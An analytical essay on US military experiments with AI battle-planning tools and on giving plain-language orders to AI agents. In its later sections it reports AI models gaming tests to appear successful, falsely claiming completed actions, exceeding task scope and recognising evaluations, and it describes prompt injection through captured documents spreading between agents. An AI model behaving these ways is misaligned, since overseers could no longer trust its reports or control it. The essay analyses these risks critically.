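In 2025, the US Air Force held three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software developers had two weeks to build tools for planning parts of an air battle. In the third experiment, the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them counted as "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Both had received the same statement of the commander's intent, but the published scores are not evidence that software works from intent better than officers do, because a workable plan may still not be what the commander wanted.

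### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The Air Force divides battle management into separate decisions, and each DASH sprint in 2025 tested one. The first, in April, tested how to decide which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable" towards something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025) describes the design in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked through one combat scenario unaided and then similar ones with the new tools. With the tools, they made decisions seven times faster, and the software generated three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's. Everyone worked unaided first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

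The task in July was to choose the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. That is roughly 300 solutions per problem from each tool. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, about 30 of every 300 solutions would still be invalid, and someone would have to find them.

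Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, was more cautious than the official announcement. He told reporters that the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people made three in 16 minutes, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described the errors as subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A reviewer could easily miss this error, because the weapon suits the target and only the weather rules it out. Claude's account is compatible with the official one, since the human teams presumably made invalid plans too.

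In the third DASH, held in September, participants had to produce complete courses of action. DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, reports that six industry teams and one team of the Air Force's own developers worked with American, British and Canadian operators. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The operators had one hour. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that people and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages. It included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, with the probability that each would defeat a given target.

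### How the best tool reached 97 per cent

The 97 per cent figure comes from a single tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told Breaking Defense that the tool's developers had standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives" in the briefing. The planning time of under a minute presumably excludes this preparation. If the translation covered the commander's intent, one of them had to read the intent and decide how to express it for the software, and Shattuck's company commanders often went wrong at the same step. The tool's score may therefore partly reflect how well a person read the briefing.

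The comparison is also between the best of seven tools and people in general. If all seven tools produced valid plans 80 per cent of the time and evaluators graded 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 90 per cent by luck alone. Luck is probably not the main explanation, since the winning tool had unusually well-prepared data. But neither DVIDS nor Breaking Defense gives the other six tools' scores, so an air force that bought one of them could not expect 97 per cent.

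The human score is also hard to generalize. Ohlund said the organizers had deliberately taken operators out of their "comfort zone". Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. They worked under time pressure with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read. A staff that included the right specialists would probably have done better than 48 per cent, although such conditions do occur in war and the software had no experience of the scenario either.

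One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told DVIDS that some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She was describing how complete those plans were, while the 97 per cent is the share of plans that passed. The two figures are compatible because a plan can be workable in outline and still leave an officer with a good deal to do.

Ohlund's team also observed no hallucinations, meaning plausible but invented output. But Claude's example involved a different fault, because the infrared sensor was real and the software had failed to account for cloud. The September experiment may not have tested for that fault. According to DVIDS, the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added it by hand, for instance by closing an airfield or delaying aircraft. If staff added no cloud over a target, a tool could score 97 per cent and still choose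 the wrong sensor on a cloudy day.

### A workable plan nobody wanted

Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation of the plans to the Air Force, but neither it nor DVIDS names the judges or the criteria. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, may have done the scoring, since it took part in all three experiments and collected data on operators' performance in the second. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, explains "viable and tactically valid" as essentially meaning that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces.

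On that reading, the score compares a plan with the available aircraft, weapons and fuel, but not with what the commander had in mind. Suppose his intent for the drifting ship is to protect the crew until a tug arrives at dawn, while keeping the refuelling aircraft free for a strike the next day. The tool offers three plans:

| Plan | Would it work tonight? | Does it serve the intent? |
|---|---|---|
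| Keep fighters overhead all night, using every refuelling aircraft | Yes | No |
| Send a nearby frigate and a drone with radar | Yes | Yes |
| Send the frigate and a drone whose camera cannot see through fog | No | Yes, once someone changes the sensor |

A tool that produced 97 versions of the first plan and three of the third would score 97 per cent, but the commander could not use any of the 100 plans as written. The three counted as failures would be closer to what he wanted than the rest, because a staff officer could fix them by changing the sensor.

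The evaluators may well have considered intent. DVIDS describes the goal of such a plan as a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent, and an experienced officer might refuse to call a plan tactically valid if it used up the next day's refuelling aircraft. But the published score would then combine feasibility and intent in one number, so a plan that failed because it ran out of fuel would count the same as one that failed because it ignored the commander's priorities.

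*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) repeats a claim that two of the tools in the July experiment ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. This would be easy to check by having the commander rank the same options and calculating the correlation between the two rankings, as Winner and colleagues did with human subordinates. Without that comparison, the tools' ranking doesn't show whether they modeled the commander's intent correctly.

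### A test with a commander in it

Shattuck's study of four battalions suggests a better test. A commander would write the intent for a DASH scenario, and the human teams and the software would both plan from it. An investigator would then write two situation reports for each problem. In one report on the drifting ship, the tug might have broken down and be due a day late, so nobody can both guard the ship and keep every refuelling aircraft free. In the other, the tug might have arrived four hours early, leaving the frigate with nothing to do.

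Before seeing any plans, the commander would record what he wanted in each situation. The teams and tools would then submit new plans, and a clerk would put them in the same format so that the commander could not tell which came from software. Specialists would check whether each plan could work. Separately, the commander would say whether he would have done the same thing and whether he would let the plan go ahead. Asking the second question would allow credit for a good plan he had not thought of, which Shattuck's scoring may have missed. He would also judge some of the plans again a month later, to show how consistent he is.

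The Air Force could usefully rerun the same problem with a different intent. This time, the commander might have no strike planned for the next day but want to hide that the ship is in trouble. Fighters circling overhead would still be wrong, but now because they would draw attention to the ship. If a tool offered the same plans for both intents, it would not be using the intent, however viable the plans were. This check needs very little of the commander's time, so the Air Force could do it first.

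In the full test, a commander would have to judge about 170 plans from each side to distinguish reliably between acceptance rates of 50 and 65 per cent. At five minutes a plan, that would take him around 28 hours. Several commanders could share the work, each judging plans written to his own intent, but the time required may be one reason to measure viability instead. Viability also matters in its own right, because no commander wants a plan that runs out of fuel.

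### Joining three tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force followed DASH with MASH (the "M" stands for "multi"). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes three tools working in sequence. The first recommends possible actions against a target, the second ranks the capabilities best suited to each action, and the third adds the support those capabilities need. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

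Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could do five or six in that time with the tool. Henley gives no figure for how many of the resulting plans were valid. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, but early trends showed a large gain in speed.

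Errors can accumulate when tools work in sequence. If each of the three is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 73 per cent of the time. A later tool also can't easily restore an option that an earlier one left out. Suppose boats approach the drifting ship, and the first tool proposes "attack the boats" but omits "tow the ship away". The second tool then finds the best weapon and the third arranges the refuelling. The final plan could pass every check of fuel and range even though the commander wanted to avoid a fight.

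In April 2025, the first tool's functions included identifying which actions were desirable. Henley's summary of MASH mentions only which actions "can be taken". She may have shortened the description. But if the developers had dropped desirability from the first step, nothing in her descriptions of the other two steps indicates that they would assess it.

The operators in MASH also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software quickly, and the organizers reported more and better plans in the second week. It is less suitable for measuring the software's quality, because the operators had helped shape the tools and had also practiced with them for a week.

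A later experiment came closer to testing intent. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organizers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, and that Ohlund said they were moving towards problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems have several viable plans, and the choice depends on what the commander is willing to give up. After each trial, Henley reports, software showed the teams "process execution metrics". The commander's own choice among the viable plans could supplement those metrics.

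### A starting point can become an anchor

Nguyen valued the machine's plans as a starting point, but an experiment at the US Army War College suggests that a starting point can also hinder a staff. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame about the Pacific held on 18 July 2025. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier games. As soon as the organizers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

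Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this only after thirty minutes of play, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one sees. That is plausible, but a confident colonel's flawed first draft might have had the same effect, and the account does not compare this team with one that received such a draft.

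Wilcox and Metcalf argue more broadly that systems like Donovan cannot reason about situations without precedent. Their evidence is an exercise on 1 July in which Army strategists developed American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The lead facilitator noticed that none of the students' proposals addressed Taiwan. Neither the scenario nor Donovan's output had mentioned it.

One exercise is too little evidence for a claim about the limits of these systems, and the two researchers call their evidence anecdotal. A general language model is trained on a great deal of text about China and Taiwan, so a direct question about regional consequences would probably have produced the missing point. The exercise is more useful as an example of implicit intent, because the facilitator expected the proposals to cover Taiwan, nobody had said so, and neither the students nor the software inferred it.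 A staff that relies on a language model to find what it has overlooked may need to know roughly what to ask about.

When the US Army War College gave later commercial models its oral comprehensive examination, no faculty member failed any of them. The examination covers strategic thinking in general. A model could pass it and, like a well-read officer new to the unit, still lack the information that the commander wants to save his refuelling aircraft.

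Some Army units have used language models for planning but left the choice of plan to people. Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade gave each staff section its own bot, trained on doctrine, for an exercise in April 2026. Bell told Breaking Defense (2026) that the brigade found the models useful but did not use them to develop courses of action, because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The DASH tools, by contrast, reportedly handled routes and fuel, which conventional software can calculate. Three staff officers from the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade write for the Modern War Institute that AI tools helped them produce three complete orders in about 23 hours each. They thought the main benefit was the time this left the commander and staff to think.

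### When cadets change their answer

Officials describe people as the safeguard against a bad machine plan, so it matters when people accept a machine's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with time limits of seven or ten seconds, in which parts of the aircraft were often hidden.

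In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the cadet could keep their first answer or switch. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from a survey of the general public in nine countries.

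Cadets switched about 40 per cent less often than the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. For the public, neither factor made a significant difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in machine advice was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may partly explain this.

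But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible, and the raw switching rates are not adjusted for this. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. The cadets' response to testing is less open to these objections because it was measured only among cadets.

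Each cadet in the experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while the team in the War College game asked Donovan first. Answering first may protect against anchoring, but the experiment did not include a group that saw the advice first. An air force could easily test this by having half its planners sketch their own plan before opening the machine's, then counting how many in each half notice that the machine's plan uses up the next day's refuelling aircraft.

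## Orders in plain language to AI agents

An officer can now give an AI agent an order in the words she would use with a corporal. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as produce text, so it can take the order "watch that road" and choose its own settings. The drone operator who had no setting for keeping the villagers unaware could mention them in the order.

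In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone argues against relying on plain-language orders to AI agents when much is at stake. He expects language models to improve but thinks ordinary language will always be a poor medium for commanding machines.

### A language made for people

Freestone defines communication as an attempt to control a receiver's behaviour without force, so a bird call, a joke and a fire order are all in a sense commands. This definition lets him compare very different systems on three points.

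| System | Complexity of commands | Ambiguity | What the receiver must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal signals | Low | Usually high | Nothing |
| Ordinary language | Can be very high | Varies, but never absent | A great deal |
| Military communications | Can be very high | Lower, thanks to training and conventions | Some shared training and culture |
| Programming languages | Can be very high | Minimal | Nothing the programmer has not supplied |

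He attributes the differences to how each communication system arose. Honeybees are close relatives and have little reason to mislead each other about pollen, while a threatened cat raises its fur to look bigger than it is. People use the same language with allies and rivals, so it works for both sharing information and hiding it. Engineers designed programming languages for machines, which have no reason to deceive the programmer.

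The evolutionary part of the argument is fairly weak, because a tool's origin doesn't determine what people can do with it. The comparison with programming is stronger. Freestone borrows five differences from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Words have several meanings, one person can appear under several descriptions, and the same thing can be phrased in many ways. Words such as "that" and "here" depend on the situation. Speakers also skip steps that listeners fill in. For example, if we hear that Ralph is an elephant and that elephants live in Africa and have tusks, we conclude that Ralph shares Africa with the other elephants but has his own tusks, although nothing in the wording distinguishes the two cases.

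From the 1960s, many programmers hoped that programming languages would gradually become more like English. That effort failed, mainly because English is ambiguous and depends on context, and Freestone infers that the gap between the two can't be closed. But he also reports that language models now write useful code from English requests, usually after some trial and error. The earlier failure shows that English can't itself be a programming language, but software may still be able to translate English into one well enough for a given job.

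Freestone's comparison also makes programming languages look safer than they are. The software behind Patriot's automatic mode, the GPS receiver's restart and the McCain's steering transfers followed definite rules, and all three surprised their operators. A programming language ensures that the machine does what the instructions state, but the author can still leave something out. The drone planner's formula was unambiguous, and it still produced a recommendation to fly low over the village.

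### What radio procedure repairs

Armies have their own ways to make language more precise. Freestone mentions phonetic alphabets, call signs and a fixed format for orders that covers the situation, the mission, its execution, logistics, and command and signals. He cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg as disasters that followed from vague orders.

Brevity codes replace a sentence with one agreed word. To a pilot, "Winchester" means that an aircraft has no weapons left, and "bingo" means that it has only enough fuel to get home, an amount the crew worked out before takeoff. Code words save time on the radio because people have already settled what they mean.

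In a readback, the receiver repeats the message. This catches a misheard grid reference, but it can miss a difference in meaning. Freestone imagines someone telling an agent to book a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7". If the order comes on Monday 5 October, the traveller may mean the 7th while the agent plans to book the 14th. The agent could correctly read back "next Wednesday" without exposing the difference. A backbrief, in which the agent states what it plans to do, would reveal the mistake if the agent said "Wednesday 14 October, 7 pm". Neither check would reveal that the traveller expected to sit with a colleague.

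Freestone recommends backbriefs as a minimum safeguard, along with structured prompts where practical. In a structured prompt, the operator fills in fixed fields instead of writing freely. This reduces ambiguity, but it also limits the operator to preset options, as the drone's settings screen does. If the form has no field for "avoid attention", the operator has nowhere to mention the village. An open text field beside the fixed ones would let the operator mention it, but would also allow some ambiguity.

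He also thinks that communication between people works partly because they trust each other, and that this trust is possible because liars face punishment and shame. Since nobody can court-martial a machine, he would keep machines out of the ranks. This is a good reason to make a person responsible for what an agent does, but punishment discourages lying much more than it prevents misunderstanding. Shattuck's company commanders had every reason to be honest with their superior, but they did what he wanted in only a third to about half of the episodes.

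### From a sentence to an action

An AI agent that misreads an order may take the wrong action, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Freestone describes four ways an agent turns words into actions. It can write and run code, send a structured request to another program, operate a computer through its screen, or send messages to people.

Part of an order can be lost when an agent passes it to other software, even if the agent interpreted the order correctly. Suppose the operator writes, "Send the convoy to the depot by the fastest road that avoids the village." The agent passes the job to route-planning software that accepts only a start, a destination and the word "fastest" or "shortest", so the request has no field for the condition about the village. A better language model would not help unless it also flagged the missing condition to the operator or checked the returned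 route against the map.

Freestone's other main worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as text. An agent summarizing captured documents may treat a line in one of them, such as "report that the road is clear", as an order. In a network of agents, a malicious instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next, like a computer virus.

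Prompt injection differs from misread intent because the operator did not write the injected orders, but it makes misread intent harder to fix. An agent needs to read messages, maps and old orders to learn what a commander means, and an enemy could plant an instruction in any source that outsiders can write to. Freestone describes a related trade-off with privacy, since an agent that knows its user better also holds more sensitive information.

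### Gaps that context can fill

Freestone's two main objections to ordinary language are that it is ambiguous and that it leaves out context. But an order can leave out different kinds of information, and only some of it is written down anywhere.

| Order to the drone | What the order leaves open | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| "Watch the road by the bridge" | Which of two bridges | On the map, if only one bridge has a road |
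| "Stay until he gets back" | Who "he" is | In an earlier message |
| "Stay until relieved", then "Save fuel for this evening" | Which order comes first | Perhaps nowhere, until the operator chooses |
| "Watch the road" | Whether the villagers may notice | Only in the platoon leader's mind |

An agent with the map and the message log could resolve the first two cases. Language's dependence on context matters less when the agent can read more of that context, though Freestone treats it as a permanent defect. In the third case, the agent can at least notice the conflict and ask about it.

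The last order looks complete. A language model that has processed plenty of text about soldiers who prefer to go unnoticed might usefully ask whether this leader does, but it could not safely assume the answer. Another platoon leader might give the same three-word order but want the villagers to see the drone, to discourage anyone from laying mines. Freestone recognizes that neither a human nor a machine can infer such expectations from the order alone.

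Freestone argues from the nature of language and from known attacks. He gives no figures for how often language models notice a gap in an order, ask about it or guess, so his case does not show how large the problem is with current models. His judgment that agents are nowhere near reliable enough to operate a user's computer dates from 2025, and one measure of their ability has changed quickly. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that in 2023, models had even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert four minutes. They now have even odds on tasks that take an expert more than 16 hours, the longest that the research organization METR can measure reliably.

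An officer can't assume that an agent that manages a hard job will manage an easy one. Nichols reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. METR has to know what counts as success to score a task, so its results provide little evidence of how agents handle orders that leave part of the goal unstated.

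A direct test would mix complete orders with orders of the four kinds in the table. Without the complete orders, an agent could score perfectly by asking about everything. For orders of the fourth kind, the commander would have to record his expectations beforehand, as Shattuck's battalion commanders did.

Suppose 20 of 100 orders have a gap. One agent asks a question about every order, so it catches all 20 gaps but interrupts the operator unnecessarily 80 times. Another asks 15 questions, 12 of them about real gaps, and guesses on the eight gaps it misses. If each of those eight orders has two equally likely readings, it will guess right about four times. Provided the agent carries out everything else correctly, an evaluator who checks only the outcome will record about 96 successes out of 100. The agent would look excellent to the operator, although it noticed only 60 per cent of the gaps.

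### Low-stakes uses and current deployments

Freestone encourages the Australian Army to use language models for summaries, translation, database searches and office work, and would let them screen text for attempted attacks. An agent could also sort reports into important and unimportant, provided that it can do nothing else and that people accept it will sometimes sort them wrongly.

He proposes much stricter limits than requiring a person to approve the final action. In his view, agents should not issue orders, interact directly with command systems, communicate with other agents or operate a user's computer, and a person should approve anything that leads to action in the outside world. He also wants the Army to freeze models at deployment and restrict even what they retain within a session, because he thinks current auditing is inadequate.

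Most of what the US military has announced for general use falls on the permitted side of his line. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and on 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information, and officials do not intend its models for combat. The Pentagon is developing separate tools for classified networks and warfighting.

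However, office work can turn into orders. The department told Congress in May that nine writers from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a task that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Other people have to carry out an operations order, so a plausible sentence that no officer meant could become someone's mission. The time saved is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the order matches the commander's intent. Freestone calls errors in office tasks relatively low-consequence only "in terms of their first-order effects", and that qualification matters in cases like this one.

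Agent Network is closer to combat. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pentagon unveiled the system on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, with military decision-making and predictive targeting as its first uses. Edwards (2026) writes in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. People keep authority over targeting decisions.

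That meets Freestone's demand for human approval but breaks his rule against operational use. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described the project as "an interoperable network of AI agents", which suggests that it would also break Freestone's rule against communication between agents. These launch announcements describe what the system is supposed to do and are not evidence that it works.

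Army Cyber Command's plans go further. By October, one of its task forces had "mapped out" a whole team of agents, including analysts, to protect networks, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

### Breaking a limit that someone wrote down

Agents can also go wrong when the order is clear. For example, a developer might find in internal tests that a new model does not reliably stay within the scope of its task, even though its instructions state that scope clearly.

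Exceeding a known limit is a different problem from failing to infer an unstated one. Suppose the drone is ordered to stay within two kilometres of the bridge but follows a truck out to three. Anyone can find the breach in the flight log without asking the platoon leader what she wanted. Engineers can also prevent it with separate software that keeps the aircraft inside the boundary, whatever the language model proposes. A low orbit over the village breaks no written rule, so neither the log nor the software would catch it. One extra sentence in the order might have prevented the low orbit, but repeating the two-kilometre limit may not help if the agent already has it and ignores it.

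Vague limits make it hard to tell whether an agent disobeyed an order or interpreted it differently. If the order was to stay "near the bridge", an agent three kilometres away may have ignored the limit or given "near" a different meaning. Tests of obedience should therefore use limits precise enough to make any breach clear.

The written context can also be false. Nichols mentions three Anthropic evaluations that led to real-world incidents after a misconfiguration gave models internet access that, according to their prompts, they lacked. An agent told it has no outside connection has some reason to treat every computer it can reach as part of the exercise. A backbrief would only have repeated the false statement, so someone had to check the network itself.

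*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains why the military should treat misalignment separately from ordinary unreliability. A misaligned system pursues an objective other than the intended one, so making it more capable may make it worse. It may also perform well in testing because both objectives lead to the same behaviour there. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. Its success in training had been a coincidence, like that of Shattuck's officers who stayed put for the wrong reason.

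CNAS also reports that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed the tests for a coding task to appear to have succeeded, even after being told not to. In conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not. Both models date from 2025, and CNAS notes that some newer models have improved. But a backbrief is less useful if the agent may misreport its own actions, so the operator also needs a log that the agent cannot edit.

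An agent that stays within its scope in a trial may also be less careful in the field, because it may recognise the trial as a test. On some misalignment tests, Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be undergoing a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

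Military work makes alignment harder because developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while an operation may require secrecy, deception and force. Leading developers now write specifications that set out whose instructions take precedence, which helps when instructions conflict. For example, a specification can establish that an operator's order outranks a sentence in a captured document. But the developer writes it long before the operation and cannot know what a particular commander has left out of an order.

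### Who writes the missing part

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, want commanders' intent built into the software before an operation. They argue that a person who only approves the final strike comes in too late, because the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave that person little choice. Their concern is fair for Agent Network, where a commander given three ready-made options can't see what the agents left out.

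Their method treats an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how quickly something changes. Intent and policy change slowly and have low frequencies, while reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part. If it works as an ordinary filter does, the resulting behaviour is

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Suppose the drone's tendency to chase passing vehicles has a strength of 10 and its tendency to hold its orbit has a strength of 6. Weighting the first by 0.2 reduces it to 2, and weighting the second by 1 leaves it at 6, so the drone holds its orbit. But if the software has no tendency to avoid attention, that part of A is zero and stays zero whatever the weight. The drone planner had the same problem.

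Annett and Giordano also allow for structured constraints, which could protect the village if somebody wrote one. They make configuring constraints part of a commander's authority, and so part of his responsibility, but don't explain how he would discover which of his expectations are missing. Speed of change is also a poor guide to importance, since swerving to avoid another aircraft is a very fast reaction that should override almost everything else. Annett and Giordano would let context decide which fast reactions to strengthen, but someone would also have to write the rules for context. They report no test of the method.

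Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, does say who would do this work. He wants the Pentagon to treat agents as subordinates under a commander, and proposes ten-person pilot units. Each would include a lawyer to set boundaries before missions and five noncommissioned officers who "turn intent into standards and mission execution". The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. This is the most practical of the proposals, because the noncommissioned officers could question their commander in person and would have time to do so.

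He admits that his own evidence is slight. Since 2023, he has run a group of agents in his basement to look for underpriced computer hardware. He had to learn by trial and error how to convey his intent to them, and when they fail, he loses his own money. But a good price is much easier to recognize than a well-executed mission, and nobody else audits the results. He asks the pilot units to keep a record of every mission order, agent tasking and human intervention. Those records would show how often people had to correct an agent and what the original order had left out.

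Two parts of his plan could make misunderstandings more dangerous. He wants agents to carry out a commander's intent when they are cut off and can't ask the commander questions. Each order would therefore need a rule for doubtful cases, such as waiting, returning or making the least harmful guess. Many of the agents may also run on the same model, so if one misreads an order, all of them may. Human subordinates tend to make different mistakes from one another, and one of them may question the order.

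The government is already working on who commands such systems. Nichols cites a national security memorandum of June 2026 that orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on the next steps towards this command, which the defence secretary had proposed two months earlier. A clear chain of command settles whose order an agent should follow, but the person giving the order can still fail to mention the village.

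Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, relies on correction after the event in *From Reliability to Fit*. He argues that reliability is a good standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check the answer. Reliability works less well for plans and predictions, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available. He would judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it fits its environment.

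Fit has three parts in his account. The team has to pick out and present relevant information, produce plausible explanations that can guide action, and revise both as results come in. Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and look for drift. These checks could reveal expectations that nobody thought to state. The platoon leader may not realize that she cares about the villagers' attention until she sees them looking up at the drone.

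Pfaff sets no thresholds for a good or bad fit, so two officers could judge the same team differently. His approach also works only if people can survive their mistakes and learn from them. He compares the team to a predator, which does not have to catch everything it chases. A planning staff may get dozens of attempts, but the Patriot director's misunderstanding was fatal the first time it had consequences.

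Feedback also has to reach the software. If the platoon leader tells her staff after the first flight that the drone was too low, they will probably remember, but a model that the army has frozen, as Freestone recommends, will not learn from the conversation. Nichols's agents have a memory outside the model that could keep the correction for later missions, but someone would have to enter it. The staff would also have to ask her whether she objected to the height, the noise or the village, because "too low" is itself an unclear order.
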